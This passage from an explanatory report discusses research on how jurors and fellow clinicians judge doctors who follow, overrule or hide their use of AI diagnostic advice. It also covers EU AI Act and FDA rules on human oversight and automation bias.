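The radiologist makes the same mistake in every version, but more participants blamed the radiologist for it when he or she had overruled a correct AI. The share was nearly 20 percentage points higher than when there was no AI, and about 25 points higher than when the AI was also wrong. Bernstein suspects that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes errors.

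A radiologist who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to follow the AI even when their own judgement is better. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers clear, and five of them really show a bleed. If the radiologist overrules every flag, five patients may sue, and jurors will learn that the AI was right each time. They will never hear about the 95 patients the radiologist spared further tests. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that this pressure burdens patients with unnecessary follow-up. The cases in the Brown experiment all involved a missed abnormality, so they don't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who harmed a patient by following a false alarm.

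The same researchers later found a way to reduce the penalty. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who overruled an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. 74.7% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

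The second radiologist followed an AI-second workflow but also looked at the scan twice, and participants may have been rewarding the extra effort. A version in which the radiologist read the scan twice with the AI's result visible both times would separate the effect of the extra effort from the effect of seeing the AI's result second. Both patients suffered the same injury, so the double reading protected only the radiologist. If hospitals adopt this workflow for legal reasons, their radiologists may also make less use of good advice, since the veterinary radiologists who wrote down an answer first rarely changed it.

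Mock jurors are only a rough guide to real trials. They judged a short written case, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and then deliberate, which puts pressure on them to conform. Most malpractice cases also settle out of court, according to Penn State. But lawyers negotiating a settlement have to guess what a jury would do, so jurors' attitudes can matter even in cases that never go to trial.

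### How colleagues judge a doctor who uses AI

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, studied a different risk, to a clinician's reputation among peers. In August and September 2024, they asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, most of them physicians, to rate a fictional doctor who recommended a new drug for a patient with diabetes. Each participant read one of three versions, chosen at random, in which the doctor used no AI, used generative AI as the main tool for deciding, or used it to verify a decision.

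| Average rating | No AI | AI to verify | AI as main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skills (1–7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Overall competence (1–7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Patient's healthcare experience (1–5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

Participants rated the doctor's clinical skills 2.14 points lower when the doctor used AI as the main tool, and 0.94 points lower when the doctor used it to verify a decision. All of these differences were statistically significant. Yet participants rated generative AI as somewhat useful for making accurate assessments (4.30 out of 7), and a version customised for their institution as more useful (4.96). Yang and colleagues did not test whether a doctor who used the customised version would still be rated lower.

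The larger penalty may be fair, because a doctor who lets a chatbot take the lead may really be exercising less judgement, and colleagues might think equally little of one who let a textbook decide. The lower rating for a doctor who only used the chatbot to check a decision is harder to justify, because checking is usually good practice. But the experiment can't show how much of the penalty is specific to AI, because it had no version in which the doctor checked with a colleague or a guideline. Yang and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who ask for advice can seem less competent, even when the advice improves their decisions.

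The clinicians who answered may not have been typical either. The invitation went to a mailing list of about 4,000 people, and 123 of those who began the survey did not finish it. Opinions may also have changed since 2024, as more clinicians have started using these tools. Patients may react similarly, though. Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *Doctors Who Use AI Perceived Less Favorably, Survey Suggests* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,276 American adults saw advertisements for family doctors. They rated doctors whose advertisements mentioned AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic.

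### Following the AI on record and hiding it from the team

These two risks can push the same doctor in opposite directions. Suppose that software in the hospital's records system warns of sepsis and a doctor doubts it. If she overrules the warning and is wrong, the record will show that the software was right, so following it is safer for her. Some hospitals already store AI findings permanently with a patient's images, according to *Radiologist burnout*.

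Now suppose she asks a chatbot on her own phone about another patient and takes its diagnosis to the team meeting. Her colleagues may think less of her if she names the source, so she has a reason to present the diagnosis as her own, and fear of blame might make her more tempted to do so. If she overrules the chatbot and nobody knows she consulted it, a jury would probably treat her like a doctor who had no AI.

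When clinicians hide their use of a model, their team can't as easily judge how much weight to give agreement among its members. If a psychiatrist and a psychologist have each privately consulted the same model, their colleagues will hear what sounds like two independent opinions. The colleagues also won't know to ask what each of them typed, so they won't find out whether the psychiatrist included a suspected diagnosis that the model then repeated.

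This prediction is based on incentives, because neither the jury experiments nor the Johns Hopkins survey observed clinicians deciding whether to follow an AI or to admit using one. But both penalties were smaller when the doctor had formed a view before turning to the AI. The design in which clinicians and the model record their answers before seeing each other's might reduce both penalties. The stored answers would show that a clinician had thought independently, and if the whole team saw the model's answer, no single member would stand out for using AI.

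### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to remain aware that they may rely on it automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need outside certification. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties for AI in such products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

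Awareness may not help much, since trained physicians in the first Lahore trial still did worse when the advice was wrong. Many staff may not know about the law either. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, a 2026 survey of 109 professionals at one Romanian centre, found that 24.8% were familiar with the EU's AI Act and 67.9% with its data protection law.

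In the United States, the risk that clinicians will over-rely on software helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA warned that automation bias is more likely when software gives one answer instead of several options, or when the decision is urgent. In January 2026, the FDA revised the guidance to be more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

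Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's guidance specifies how a team should use a model's advice, including whether members should record their own opinions first, whether a doctor must tell colleagues about consulting a chatbot, and who decides when a nurse agrees with the model and the consultant does not. A general chatbot on a doctor's phone may fall outside both sets of rules if its developer does not intend it for medical use.

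When a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data, such as their face, the AI Act generally requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act has no equivalent rule for diagnoses.
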